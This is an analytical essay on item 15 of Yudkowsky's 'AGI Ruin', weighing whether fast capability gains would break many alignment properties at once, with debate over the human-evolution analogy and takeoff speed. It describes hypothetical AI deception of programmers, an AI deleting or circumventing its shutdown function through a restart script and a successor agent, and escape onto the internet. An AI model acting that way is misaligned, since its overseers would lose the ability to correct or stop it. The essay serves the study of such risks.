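# Lethality 15: the claim that fast capability gains would break many alignment properties at once

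## What item 15 claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 reasons why such a system is likely to be lethal. It was written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In the headline sentence of item 15, as MIRI's edition prints it, Yudkowsky writes that fast gains in capability "seem likely, and may break lots of previous alignment-required invariants simultaneously".

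An AI may behave well today because of conditions that happen to hold at its present level of ability. If its abilities rise quickly, many of those conditions could stop holding at about the same time, before anyone has found and fixed the resulting problems.

"Alignment" usually means that an AI reliably acts as its developers intend. Yudkowsky sets a much lower bar in the list, where he counts alignment as solved if anyone survives. He would accept an AGI that carried out some enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. An AI that became rude or lazy after an upgrade would therefore not count as a failure under item 15. He also thinks the problem can be solved. He guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in six months. His concern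 is that people have to solve the problem without that textbook and before a deadline.

### Distribution shift and invariants

Item 15 is the last of six items that Yudkowsky grouped under the heading "The distributional leap". Developers train an AI on some range of situations, called the training distribution, and then use it in others. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, defines distributional shift as a mismatch between the two and treats it as one of two essential causes of misalignment. The other is reward hacking, where the rewards used in training differ from what people wanted.

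*Context disaster*, an article on Arbital, a wiki where Yudkowsky worked out many of these ideas before 2022, explains the difficulty with an analogy. Random draws from one barrel support statistical guarantees about later draws from that barrel, but not about draws from a different one. Similarly, tests on a weak AI don't support such guarantees about a stronger one. They can still be some evidence, since the two AIs may be alike, and the dispute is over how much.

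An invariant, in mathematics and programming, is something that stays true while other things change. An alignment-required invariant is a condition that has held so far and must go on holding if the AI's good behaviour is to continue. Item 15 contains no examples drawn from AI, so the following are illustrations and not Yudkowsky's own:

- Human reviewers can judge the AI's output. While an engineer can follow every line of the code an AI writes, the engineer's approval tracks the quality of the code. Once the code outruns the engineer, training on approval rewards whatever looks good.
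- The AI has no real chance to escape. Under that condition, an AI that would leave if it could and an AI that would stay behave identically, and tests cannot separate them.
- The AI cannot tell a test from real use. When it can, good marks in testing stop being much evidence about anything else.

Each of these depends on how the AI's abilities relate to its surroundings, so it can stop holding even if the AI's goals don't change.

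Arbital gives the example of an AI trained to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its tasks well. Later, when it can model people better and has more options, it can produce the most smiles by administering heroin. Let U be what the AI pursues and V what humans value, with V = 0 if the AI is never run. Let π₁ be the policy that scores highest on U among a narrow set of options, and π₂ the one that scores highest among a wider set. The problem arises when the expected value of V is positive under π₁ and negative under π₂. U hasn't changed, but the best available way of getting U is no longer one that people like.

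The same notation covers deception, which the article treats as a separate case. In this case, the programmers expect the early policy to lead to a good outcome, while the AI already expects a bad one. The AI behaves well in the meantime because the programmers would alter it if they saw it misbehave.

### The four premises

Item 15 compresses four premises into two sentences. Yudkowsky does not number them, and he words them with very different degrees of confidence.

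- **P1, speed.** AI capabilities will rise fast. Such gains "seem likely".
- **P2, breakage.** The rise will break many alignment-required invariants. It "may" do so.
- **P3, simultaneity.** The breaks will come at about the same time. Here Yudkowsky writes that he would "expect" many of the problems to appear "approximately simultaneously" after a sharp gain.
- **P4, foresight.** The operators will not have foreseen enough of the problems. This enters only as a condition on P3: "Given otherwise insufficient foresight by the operators".

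Yudkowsky says "may", which is compatible with a chance of one in ten, and he gives no probability for any of the four claims. He refers to "a lot" of the problems, not all of them. He also gives no argument for P4 within item 15, although P3 as he states it depends on P4. So the item is much more modest than the essay's title, and someone could accept all of it while thinking that the burst of failures will probably never come. To get from item 15 to the expectation of ruin, a reader has to replace "may" with something like "will" and find a case for P4 elsewhere in the list.

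People can also reject one premise and accept the other in practice. In August 2022 eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave their views on each item, and *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects them without attribution. Item 15 was among the most controversial in its group. One respondent rejected P1 but accepted P2 given P1, doubting that fast gains were likely but agreeing that they would break invariants if they happened. Another mostly agreed with the item and added that fast gains need not be discontinuous. That seems to be the right reading of the text. A gain is fast in the relevant sense if it outpaces people's ability to find and fix what goes wrong, and a smooth but steep curve can do that too.

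A weaker worry requires little beyond P1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that sudden increases in capability would leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place. Yudkowsky's concern goes beyond safeguards that haven't been built yet and also covers whatever is already in place and working. It therefore requires P2 and P3 as well, which makes item 15 harder to establish.

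### New problems, or old fixes that fail

There are two ways to read the claim that many things break at once.

On the new-problems reading, a capable AI runs into many difficulties that its weaker predecessors never had, and they arise together. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a reader's digest of the list, takes item 15 this way. It describes several failures that the programmers did not foresee and that, from the operators' point of view, happen at the same time. The digest attributes the speed to recursive self-improvement, but item 15 does not depend on that. Yudkowsky's wording favours the new-problems reading, since he writes of problems that "appear".

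On the failed-fixes reading, developers encounter the difficulties earlier, patch them, and see the patches work. The patches then fail at the same time when the AI becomes much more capable. Item 15 does not state this, but items 12 and 14 come close. In item 12 Yudkowsky warns that problems "may recur after being suppressed by a first patch". His language in item 14 is far stronger than in item 15. He predicts there that training against a dangerous behaviour in a toy setting would produce local patches to the AI's thinking, and that these would break "with near-certainty" inside a superintelligence.

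He had made the argument for this earlier. In Arbital's *Patch resistance* the claim is that anything developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably "break hard" at a much higher one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* supplies the mechanism. Suppose an AI ranks some action X highest and its developers add a penalty that rules out X. The next-best action is then likely to be whatever most resembles X without triggering the penalty. The shutdown button is the standard example:

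1. The programmers write a shutdown function, and the AI, once it can modify itself, deletes it.
2. They penalise deletion, and the AI writes a function that restarts it after each shutdown.
3. They penalise running after a shutdown, and the AI builds a separate agent to carry on its work while it is technically off.

Each patch removes one expression of the tendency and leaves the tendency alone. With few options available, the patch can look like a cure.

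The two readings call for different precautions. If the danger is new problems, it helps to forecast them and provoke them early in the laboratory. If the danger is failed fixes, a long record of problems found and solved is less reassuring than it looks, because every fix was made when the AI had fewer ways around it. In that case, it would help to have some reason to think that a fix removed the underlying tendency. The example assumes an AI that searches hard for ways to get what it pursues, and the failed-fixes reading is much less convincing for systems that do not work like that.

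### What item 15 adds to its neighbours

Most of the material for item 15 is already in earlier items. Item 10 describes the basic problem. Developers cannot train an AI by letting it do lethal things and penalising the results, so they must train it in safe conditions and hope that what it learns carries over to dangerous ones. One of the DeepMind respondents asked why anyone should rely on this instead of training for the right behaviour in dangerous conditions. Item 10 already includes Yudkowsky's answer, which is that such training would mean running a dangerous system before it was aligned.

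According to item 12, greater intelligence is a drastic shift in distribution even if nothing else about the AI's situation changes, because it opens up new actions in the world and probably even more new ways of thinking.

Item 13 adds that many problems of superintelligence will not naturally appear at safe levels of capability. Yudkowsky roughly estimates how many by considering one such problem, an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is to deceive its programmers. If we know nothing else, we might guess that this problem falls in the middle of the order in which problems first appear, so about half would appear after it. He presents this as a guess made in ignorance. The example matters because once an AI is deceptive, observing its behaviour becomes a poor way to discover the problems that appear later.

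The argument for P4 is here too. Yudkowsky writes that foresight would help to the extent that people forecast all the later problems, produce them early, and find solutions that still work when the real problems arrive. He thinks this sounds hard. Several of the DeepMind respondents were more hopeful. One pointed to existing small-scale examples of AIs tampering with their rewards or pursuing the wrong goal in new settings, and another expected that researchers would get demonstrations of the problems. These replies mainly address whether problems can be produced early, and say less about whether anyone will forecast them all.

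Item 14 concerns problems that may not appear until the stakes are real, such as when an AI has an option to defeat its creators and correctly expects it to succeed. Yudkowsky also observes that the operators will have no experience of that situation, so their methods may fail along with the AI's good behaviour.

All four items relate problems to levels of capability, and item 15 adds time. Suppose, for illustration, that ten problems each set in at a different level, evenly spaced. If AI takes five years to pass through the whole range, developers meet a new problem every six months and can work on each before the next. If it takes five weeks, they meet two a week, even though the thresholds are the same. So part of P3 almost follows from P1, even if the problems have nothing in common. A stronger version, in which a single change makes many safeguards fail at once, would hold even if progress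 were slower, but it needs a separate argument. The DeepMind team's shorthand title for item 15, "Capability gains from intelligence are correlated", suggests one such argument, though it describes abilities improving together and doesn't mention safeguards.

### The first critical try

Given time and a working laboratory, engineers can repair ten simultaneous failures as well as one, and they may even learn more from the ten. Item 15 therefore threatens everyone only in combination with item 3, where Yudkowsky argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running an AI of dangerous intelligence. One of his examples is an AI that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacked. People can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but a sufficiently catastrophic error by a stronger one would leave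 nobody alive to learn from it.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, restates the point as a mismatch between the AI that people can safely test and the AI that they need to have tested already. The two operate under different conditions because only the second has a realistic option of killing everyone. One of the DeepMind respondents remarked that item 3 is a truism if "dangerous" just means that failure implies extinction. That is nearly right, but the substantive question is whether the AIs that come just before the critical one are similar enough to stand in for it.

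Item 3 does not depend on item 15, because slow progress still ends in a first critical try. A commenter in the discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* points out that moving continuously from failures you can learn from to a failure that kills the observer does not remove the need to generalize across the gap. Fast progress would change how prepared developers are when they reach that first critical try. If problems appear one at a time, the early ones give warning and leave time to ask what else the same weakness might affect, whereas if many appear at once, every fix has to be ready beforehand.

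If the burst comes while the AI is still too weak to do irreparable harm, the developers will be alarmed and have many problems to fix, but they will probably be safer for it. If the gain carries the AI past the dangerous level before they can respond, item 3 applies. P1 to P4 don't settle which of these to expect. Yudkowsky's evidence on the timing is the history of the human species. He argues that the break came late, just before humans became dangerous to the natural selection that had shaped them.

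## The evidence from human evolution

### Yudkowsky's case

Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, adjusts the network's internal numbers again and again in whatever direction improves its score. Natural selection does something loosely similar to genes. Its measure is inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, either directly or through relatives. Yudkowsky treats both as outer optimizers, meaning search processes that can produce an inner optimizer, a system with goals of its own. The human mind is such a system. In MIRI's edition of the list, the argument from it goes roughly like this:

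1. Natural selection judged our ancestors by one simple and exact measure.
2. It produced general intelligence, but the resulting minds did not have fitness as their goal. People had hunger, lust and affection, which led to children in the conditions of the time.
3. Humans then became much more capable. Yudkowsky describes a 50,000-year takeoff of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. For about 40,000 of those years, up to and including the start of farming, behaviour and fitness stayed together.
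4. Late in the process people acquired a great deal of new technology, including contraception. They reflected on themselves much more and took more of their behaviour from culture. All this came in "one very fast burst" by the standards of natural selection.
5. Many of the conditions that had tied behaviour to fitness failed together, just before humans became a threat to the process that had made them.

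Yudkowsky uses the case to support P2 and P3 and to make a point about timing. Someone who checked on humans during the first 40,000 years would have found nothing wrong, but that record would have been a poor guide to what came next.

Yudkowsky expects critics to reply that gradient descent is different, for example in having "less of an information bottleneck". Natural selection can affect a brain only through the genome, which is far too small to specify everything an adult knows and wants, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network directly. He answers that such critics rely on cases where no outer optimizer produced a general intelligence and neglect human evolution, the one case where an outer optimizer did. He adds that readers should be especially sceptical of critics who don't name an equally lethal problem that will occur instead. The first point is reasonable advice about weighing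 evidence, but it doesn't show that the bottleneck is irrelevant. The second is odd, since a critic who thinks the danger is smaller would have no equally lethal problem to name.

### When the breaks happened

Falling birth rates are probably a real break between behaviour and fitness, and if so, they are the clearest one. They would not be a break if parents left more descendants in the long run by raising two children well than by raising six in poverty. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested this idea on Swedish families and found that having few children improved the descendants' social position but lowered long-term fitness. Birth rates also fell while living standards were rising, which is puzzling because biologists expect animals to reproduce more when resources are plentiful, as *Maternal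 Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* points out.

According to *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, women had five to seven children for much of human history, and high infant mortality kept the population in check. *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France* (Blanc, 2023) uses online family trees to date the first lasting decline in fertility to about 1760, in France. Most of Europe followed in the later nineteenth century. *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* (Economics Observatory) reports that the world average was still above five births per woman in the 1960s and had fallen to about 2.25 by 2023. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that global fertility is probably now below the replacement rate for the first time, but the United Nations' central projection puts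 that two decades away (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*).

The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960. Sugar became an everyday food in Britain during the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Sugar is a weaker example than the pill because the diseases caused by eating too much of it mostly appear after the childbearing years, so they reduce fitness only slightly.

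Paige and Perreault (2024) infer that our ancestors probably relied on cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it learned from the last, by about 600,000 years ago. Their paper, *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, compares ancient tools with what toolmakers can achieve without inherited know-how, estimated from other primates' tools and from toolmaking experiments. Tools became clearly more complex than this baseline only after about 600,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a wider range for the earliest evidence, from roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago.

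The table converts these dates into generations of 20 years.

| Change | Approximate date | Generations ago |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative culture | At least 600,000 years ago | 30,000 |
| Start of Yudkowsky's takeoff | 50,000 years ago | 2,500 |
| Farming, on Yudkowsky's dating | 10,000 years ago | 500 |
| Fertility decline in France | 1760 | 13 |
| Fertility decline in most of Europe | From 1850–1900 | 6 to 9 |
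| Contraceptive pill | 1960 | 3 |

The breaks were not simultaneous on a human timescale, since two centuries separate the French fertility decline from the pill. The French managed without modern contraceptives, mainly through withdrawal, a method known since antiquity. Blanc attributes the change to the Catholic Church's loss of influence, and finds that fertility fell more than a century earlier in regions that secularized than in those that did not. The means of limiting births therefore existed long before people became willing to use them so widely, which fits Yudkowsky's remark about culture better than his remark about technology.

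The breaks look simultaneous on evolution's timescale. They happened over thirteen generations, about half a percent of the 2,500 in Yudkowsky's takeoff, and natural selection has no foresight and can do very little in that time. But a human overseer who noticed the falling French birth rate in 1780 would have had 180 years to prepare for the contraceptive pill.

The speed of AI capability gains should be measured against the time developers need to notice a problem and respond. Developers can stop a training run within a day. Human evolution shows that several safeguards can fail before a process as slow as natural selection can respond. This supports P3 for AI only if AI capabilities also grow faster than the people overseeing them can respond, which is P1.

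The archaeology partly weakens and partly supports Yudkowsky's argument. The growth of culture looks much less like a single burst than he suggests. But if people relied on cumulative culture for 600,000 years before birth rates collapsed, the misleadingly good record also lasted much longer than 40,000 years.

### Pope's calculation

Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean the point at which an AI's capabilities start to work far outside its training while its alignment does not. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope accepts that human capabilities took off, but argues that they did so for a reason peculiar to evolution, which is that culture removed a bottleneck.

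According to Pope, animals in most species pass on their genes but not what they learn. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second, which Pope considers conservative, and a generation lasts 20 years. Each person then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection makes one. If just 1/10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation through culture, that is still about 120,000 updates, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

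The inputs are guesses, and the calculation counts one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, though Pope thinks brain updates are probably worth more. The conclusion holds even with large errors. If only a millionth of what people learn reached the next generation, culture would still change about 1,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

So an enormous amount of learning was lost with every generation, and human capabilities grew quickly once people began to keep some of it. Pope sees no similar untapped source of gains in AI. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, instead of spreading it over millions of small learners and deleting each one. They do train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses several times more computation than the last, so reusing the earlier work would not help much. If every model used ten times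 the computation of its predecessor, for example, all the earlier runs together would use only about 11% as much computation as the newest.

Researchers have tried training methods with one learning loop inside another. In one of Pope's examples, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times more computation than the outer loop, far below the ratio of billions in the human case. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop's computation. Pope argues that to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, a developer would have to build an inner optimizer whose training signal had nothing to do with human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Pope allows that AI could still take off quickly by other routes, and expects alignment techniques to mostly keep working if it does.

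This calculation is about speed. Pope's separate argument about alignment properties breaking is that ancestral and modern humans are different training runs. A brain keeps learning from birth, using rewards and errors from its own surroundings, so people in modern cities learned from modern life, rather than being trained as foragers and then moved there. On this view, ancestral and modern humans are two systems that learned from different data, rather than one trained system behaving differently in new conditions. Human history is therefore not an example of the distribution shift that worries Yudkowsky.

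Modern people do grow up in modern conditions, but adults also change their behaviour when new options appear. A woman who was 30 in 1960 had grown up without the pill and could still decide to take it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, makes a different objection. He argues that developers will also train each new and more capable system on new data with new methods, so it is not reassuring if fresh training runs can end up with such different aims.

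### Does culture explain the jump?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputes Pope's biology. Animals pass on more than genes, through imitation, teaching, chemical signals and changes to their surroundings such as beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same. That could give young monkeys a rich channel for copying their parents. If animals had such channels all along, it is strange that such a large reserve went unused.

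Kulveit suggests that the turning point may have been culture, a second evolutionary process that began once ideas spread faster than they died out. He illustrates this with a fantasy world in which repeating a particular 128-bit spell exactly raises a person's fitness by half. People there could be well able to pass on 128 bits but not have found the spell, and progress would be sudden once somebody did. A commenter replied that animals' ways of passing on information are far weaker than speech, and that copying an action does not convey why it works. Pope could then restate the claim to say that animals pass some things on but don't keep improving on them.

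Even so, the archaeological dates don't fit the simple version of Pope's account well. People took more than half a million years to get from the first complex stone tools to farming, which is too long if culture ran 100,000 times faster than genes from the start. Either early humans passed on much less than one part in 10,000 of what they learned, or they lacked something besides a way to pass things on. A commenter on Pope's essay argues that the calculation might explain why behaviourally modern humans pulled ahead of other hominins, but not why complex farming societies later pulled ahead of other humans.

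Genes also kept changing while culture grew. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* describes evidence that toolmaking and the brain may have shaped each other, which makes it hard to tell from modern humans what started the process. Kulveit observes that chihuahuas are much more harmless than wolves, but this is not because their ancestors had a latent harmlessness.

These doubts matter because Pope's conclusion is conditional. If we understand why humans took off, and if that reason does not apply to AI, then we should not use evolution to forecast AI at all. This seems right, but anyone who is unsure of either condition should still give the human case some weight. Mowshowitz reaches a similar view by imagining a history in which civilization took millions of years of steady progress and people consciously maximized their fitness throughout. Most people would find that history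 reassuring about AI, so what actually happened should worry them at least a little. He also questions why the ratio has to be in the billions, since an inner optimizer only needs to outperform whatever is meant to keep it in check.

### Ev and the animal breeders

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, agreed with Pope in 2025 that natural selection is too unlike AI training to support detailed lessons. But he thinks Pope explains only the first of three ingredients in open-ended learning:

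- **Generation.** People come up with ideas and pass them on.
- **Selection.** They keep the ideas that seem true or useful. Sometimes an experiment decides, and sometimes people rely on discernment, a sense of whether an idea hangs together.
- **Accumulation.** They build new ideas on the ones that survived, with no obvious limit.

Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without any new data. Byrnes judged in January 2025 that public AI models did not yet combine all three ingredients to any significant degree. He also remarked that AI had not yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own, but that is no longer true. Mathematics is unusual, though, because proof-checking software can do the selecting. In law or military strategy, an AI would have to rely much more on discernment.

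A learner with all three ingredients keeps inventing options it never encountered in training, so it causes its own distribution shift. Its beliefs can stay accurate, since plans based on false beliefs tend to fail. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that has diverged from what the designer intended.

To illustrate this without relying on natural selection, Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high genetic fitness. Ev gave them a powerful ability to learn and sensible drives such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sweet food. She tested them in Africa, saw that they did well, and left. When she returned in 2025, she found ice cream, hormonal birth control, people taking drugs to suppress the appetite she had given them, and people exploring imaginary landscapes from their sofas. The drives still worked much as she had built them,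 but they now led to behavior she hadn't expected.

Pope's complaint about evolution's wasteful bottleneck doesn't apply to this story, because Ev designs the learner deliberately. The story supports P2 well but P3 much less, because Ev sees only the end result and doesn't know whether her surprises arrived together. It is also somewhat reassuring about P4. Byrnes notes that some contraceptive methods and psychoactive drugs already existed in Ev's test environment, so a more careful designer could have noticed a few hints.

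Ev's biggest mistake was to leave for 100,000 years. Byrnes accepts that real-time supervision would make a big difference, but doubts that people will keep up with AIs that learn in this way. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who published a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky in June 2022, is more hopeful. Disagreement 18 is that animal breeding is a better analogy than natural selection, because developers can shape training deliberately. Christiano thinks that if breeders had selected humans for friendliness and for accepting correction, humans would quite plausibly have those traits across the whole range of their present behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of current humans.

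Breeding does seem closer to what AI developers do, and the comparison considerably weakens the original example. But breeders mostly select on what they can see. Unlike a dog, a sufficiently capable person could work out that they were in a breeding programme and act friendly to be selected. Yudkowsky makes the same point about AI in item 17. The analogy is therefore most convincing when AIs cannot yet deceive their overseers, or when overseers have some way to look inside the AIs.

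Mowshowitz adds that human culture was never entirely unsupervised. Communities that had few children, such as monastic orders, limited their own growth. Natural selection also constrained culture, but its control has weakened as cultural change has sped up. Whether breeders would do better than natural selection depends largely on whether they can keep pace with cultural change.

### Have humans abandoned fitness?

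Jacob Cannell rejects the premise that alignment broke in human evolution. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures success by the number of copies of human genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. Cannell regards condom use as a detail of the design and thinks that only the score matters. He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of earlier civilizations that died out that way.

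Commenters object that natural selection favours genes that become more common *relative to* rival genes, whatever happens to the total. If a gene's carriers have slightly more young than their neighbours, the gene will spread to everyone, even if each copy slightly lowers the fertility of the whole species and the species then goes extinct. This seems right as biology, and by this relative standard most people today fall far short of the fitness they could achieve.

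Cannell's measure is still relevant to item 15, because the closest equivalent of Yudkowsky's low bar for alignment is the survival of the species, and humans have survived so far. The human case is thus fairly strong evidence that behaviour can diverge from the measure that shaped it, but much weaker evidence that the result is catastrophic by that measure.

Cannell also expects the problem to correct itself, because genes that make people deliberately want children will spread if other drives fail. There is little sign of this yet. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that where women's lifetime birth rates have fallen low, they have not rebounded. A few generations is too short a time to rule out a genetic response, but a correction that takes centuries would not help developers who have to get the first critical try right.

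Katja Grace, an AI researcher, makes a broader version of Cannell's claim in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*. She argues that natural selection ultimately favours whatever tends to exist, and that humans may do extremely well at existing, perhaps even spreading to other galaxies. One commenter replied that survival is useful for almost any goal, so humans can be expected to pursue it whatever else they want. The same would be true of an AI. Developers could be much more optimistic if they wanted only an AI that was good at surviving, but they want it to care about something it would not need for its own purposes.

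## Whether capabilities will rise too fast to respond

Human history is a poor guide to how quickly AI will improve, so P1 has to be judged on evidence about AI itself. P4 should be assessed together with P1, because the time people need to respond depends on how well they have prepared.

### Speed and repair time

A discontinuous gain is a jump well above the earlier trend, with no systems in between. It can still leave plenty of time to respond. If an AI's abilities jumped overnight and then stayed level for five years, its developers would have five years to deal with the consequences. They would have almost no time if its abilities doubled every week, even though that growth would be smooth.

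Suppose a rise in capability causes twelve problems, and one team takes a month to fix each. If a problem arrives every two months, the team fixes each one before the next appears. If all twelve arrive at once, the team fixes the last after a year. The amount of work is the same, but the time each problem stays open adds up to 12 months in the first case and 78 in the second.

Twelve teams could clear the backlog in a month, and developers who could switch the AI off for a year might not mind the delay. If the developers had predicted nine of the problems and had the repairs ready, one team could fix the other three in three months. So either slow progress or good foresight can be enough for developers to keep up.

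### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Christiano disputes both premises in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his list from June 2022. In disagreement 1 he accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn a lot from earlier experiments, because researchers can build small models of alignment failures and see which remedies work. In disagreement 16 he similarly thinks researchers can produce and study in advance the problems that Yudkowsky expects to appear late.

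Yudkowsky pictures developers who align a weak AI and then hope that its good behaviour survives a large jump in intelligence. Christiano answers in disagreement 9 that developers will keep training the AI as it gets smarter, so its good behaviour only has to survive one small step at a time. This is a good reply if the steps are small. It is less convincing for the step at which an AI first becomes able to defeat its overseers, because a slight increase in ability there makes a large difference to what the AI can do without being stopped.

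Christiano also thinks, in disagreement 10, that the arguments for sharp gains fail. The best-known argument is that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build spaceships. Christiano replied in 2018 that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, so a small change could produce a large gain in technological ability, whereas AI companies try to make their systems useful at every stage. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it opened one, but few companies that care about profit would miss such an easy gain for years.

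In disagreements 4 and 7, Christiano expects AI that improves AI to look like ordinary research, with AIs gradually getting better at it. He sees no special threshold at which an AI becomes smart enough to improve itself. He expects the same AIs to speed up alignment research.

How much that helps depends on how much AI speeds up capabilities research and alignment repairs. If AI makes capabilities research four times faster, the twelve problems arrive every two weeks instead of every two months, and the team keeps up only if AI makes its repairs at least twice as fast. It might not, because a capabilities researcher can often check an idea against a benchmark, while an alignment repair may look successful and fail later. Developers would also have to trust the AIs doing the repairs.

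Christiano thinks the change from AI with large effects to an unrecognisably transformed world is more likely to take years than decades, with a real chance that it will take only months. In 2022 Alexander put Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff, a rapid rise to AI far beyond human ability, at about one in three. A rise over a few months would overwhelm the single team in the example even without a sudden jump. Christiano is therefore much closer to accepting P1 than his reputation as a gradualist suggests.

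### Yudkowsky's case for thresholds

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in September 2021. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong measure. He argued that regulation could keep AI from having much effect on the economy before an AI killed everyone, so he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until then.

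Yudkowsky's main argument was that gradual changes can have abrupt effects. In a nuclear reactor, the multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its starting size, while one with a factor of 1.001 has grown to about 22,000 times its starting size. He made a similar point about deception. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing still has reason to behave, because its operators may catch it, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything.

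Christiano replied that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, not when it is already a million times faster. He expected progress at that point to be perhaps twice as fast as before. He imagined AI doubling the speed of research, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, the fifth after the initial one takes eleven days, and the whole series ends within a year. A shortage of computer chips or some other limit would presumably end it sooner. Research in this scenario speeds up without a sudden jump, but it would still leave developers very little time, so Christiano's own picture can lead to P1.

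Yudkowsky no longer thought that fast gains required an AI to improve itself. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat from earlier that month, he said that simple designs had turned out to improve surprisingly fast with more computing power. He thought this made it more plausible that AI would spend some time at interesting levels of capability short of superintelligence, though he was not sure this would help. It probably would help somewhat, since developers could study AIs that were capable but not yet lethal.

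It is still unclear who was right. In late 2021, Christiano expected that scaling up known methods would produce only crude theorem-proving and automated research within five years. AIs have since proved long-standing conjectures, so he seems to have underestimated how far AI would get. He could still be right that AI improves gradually, because it could have reached this level early through many small steps.

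The shape also depends on the scale used to measure capability. When Christiano spoke of measuring the rate of progress, Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is still no good answer, because no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports progress on a benchmark, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. Item 15 can avoid this difficulty because P1 depends on the number of months between the first sign of a problem and when it becomes dangerous.

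The DeepMind researchers who commented on Yudkowsky's list also disagreed about P1. Besides the respondent who rejected it, one agreed with item 15, saying that AI development and the world in general would probably get very crazy very fast once AI reached roughly human level. Another mostly agreed but called this a guess about the nature of intelligence. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists some questions behind the researchers' disagreements, including whether capabilities would increase smoothly and whether AIs would become useful for alignment before they became capable of advanced deception. Christiano's hope that AI will speed up the repairs depends heavily on the answer to the second question.

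### AI that speeds up AI research

Although Pope rejects the comparison with human evolution, he thinks AI could still take off quickly in two ways. In the first, AIs contribute to AI research, and progress accelerates sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. In the second, AIs seek out training data that gives them useful new abilities. For example, an AI trying to get better at bioengineering might gather and analyse biological data much faster than human scientists do.

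Pope expects either route to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to manage, because researchers can already experiment with both on current systems. He also expects the gains to be less general, since a sudden gain in many fields would need new data in many fields. Being less abrupt than culture is not very reassuring on its own, because Pope estimates that culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes, and AI developers could be in serious trouble if progress became just ten times faster.

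AI companies are already on the first route. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before April 2026, estimates that AI tools made research engineering about 1.4 times faster at the start of the year, and about 1.6 times faster a few months later at OpenAI and Anthropic. This looks much more like Christiano's gradual improvement than a threshold.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's research sped up over the previous year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to interpret it.

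Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power as well, and that some of the acceleration came from this. In his model, software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

Ten times as much labour with the same computers would then give only about 3.5 times as much progress. If this is roughly right, a company that suddenly gained many AI researchers would also need many more chips to make equally sudden progress.

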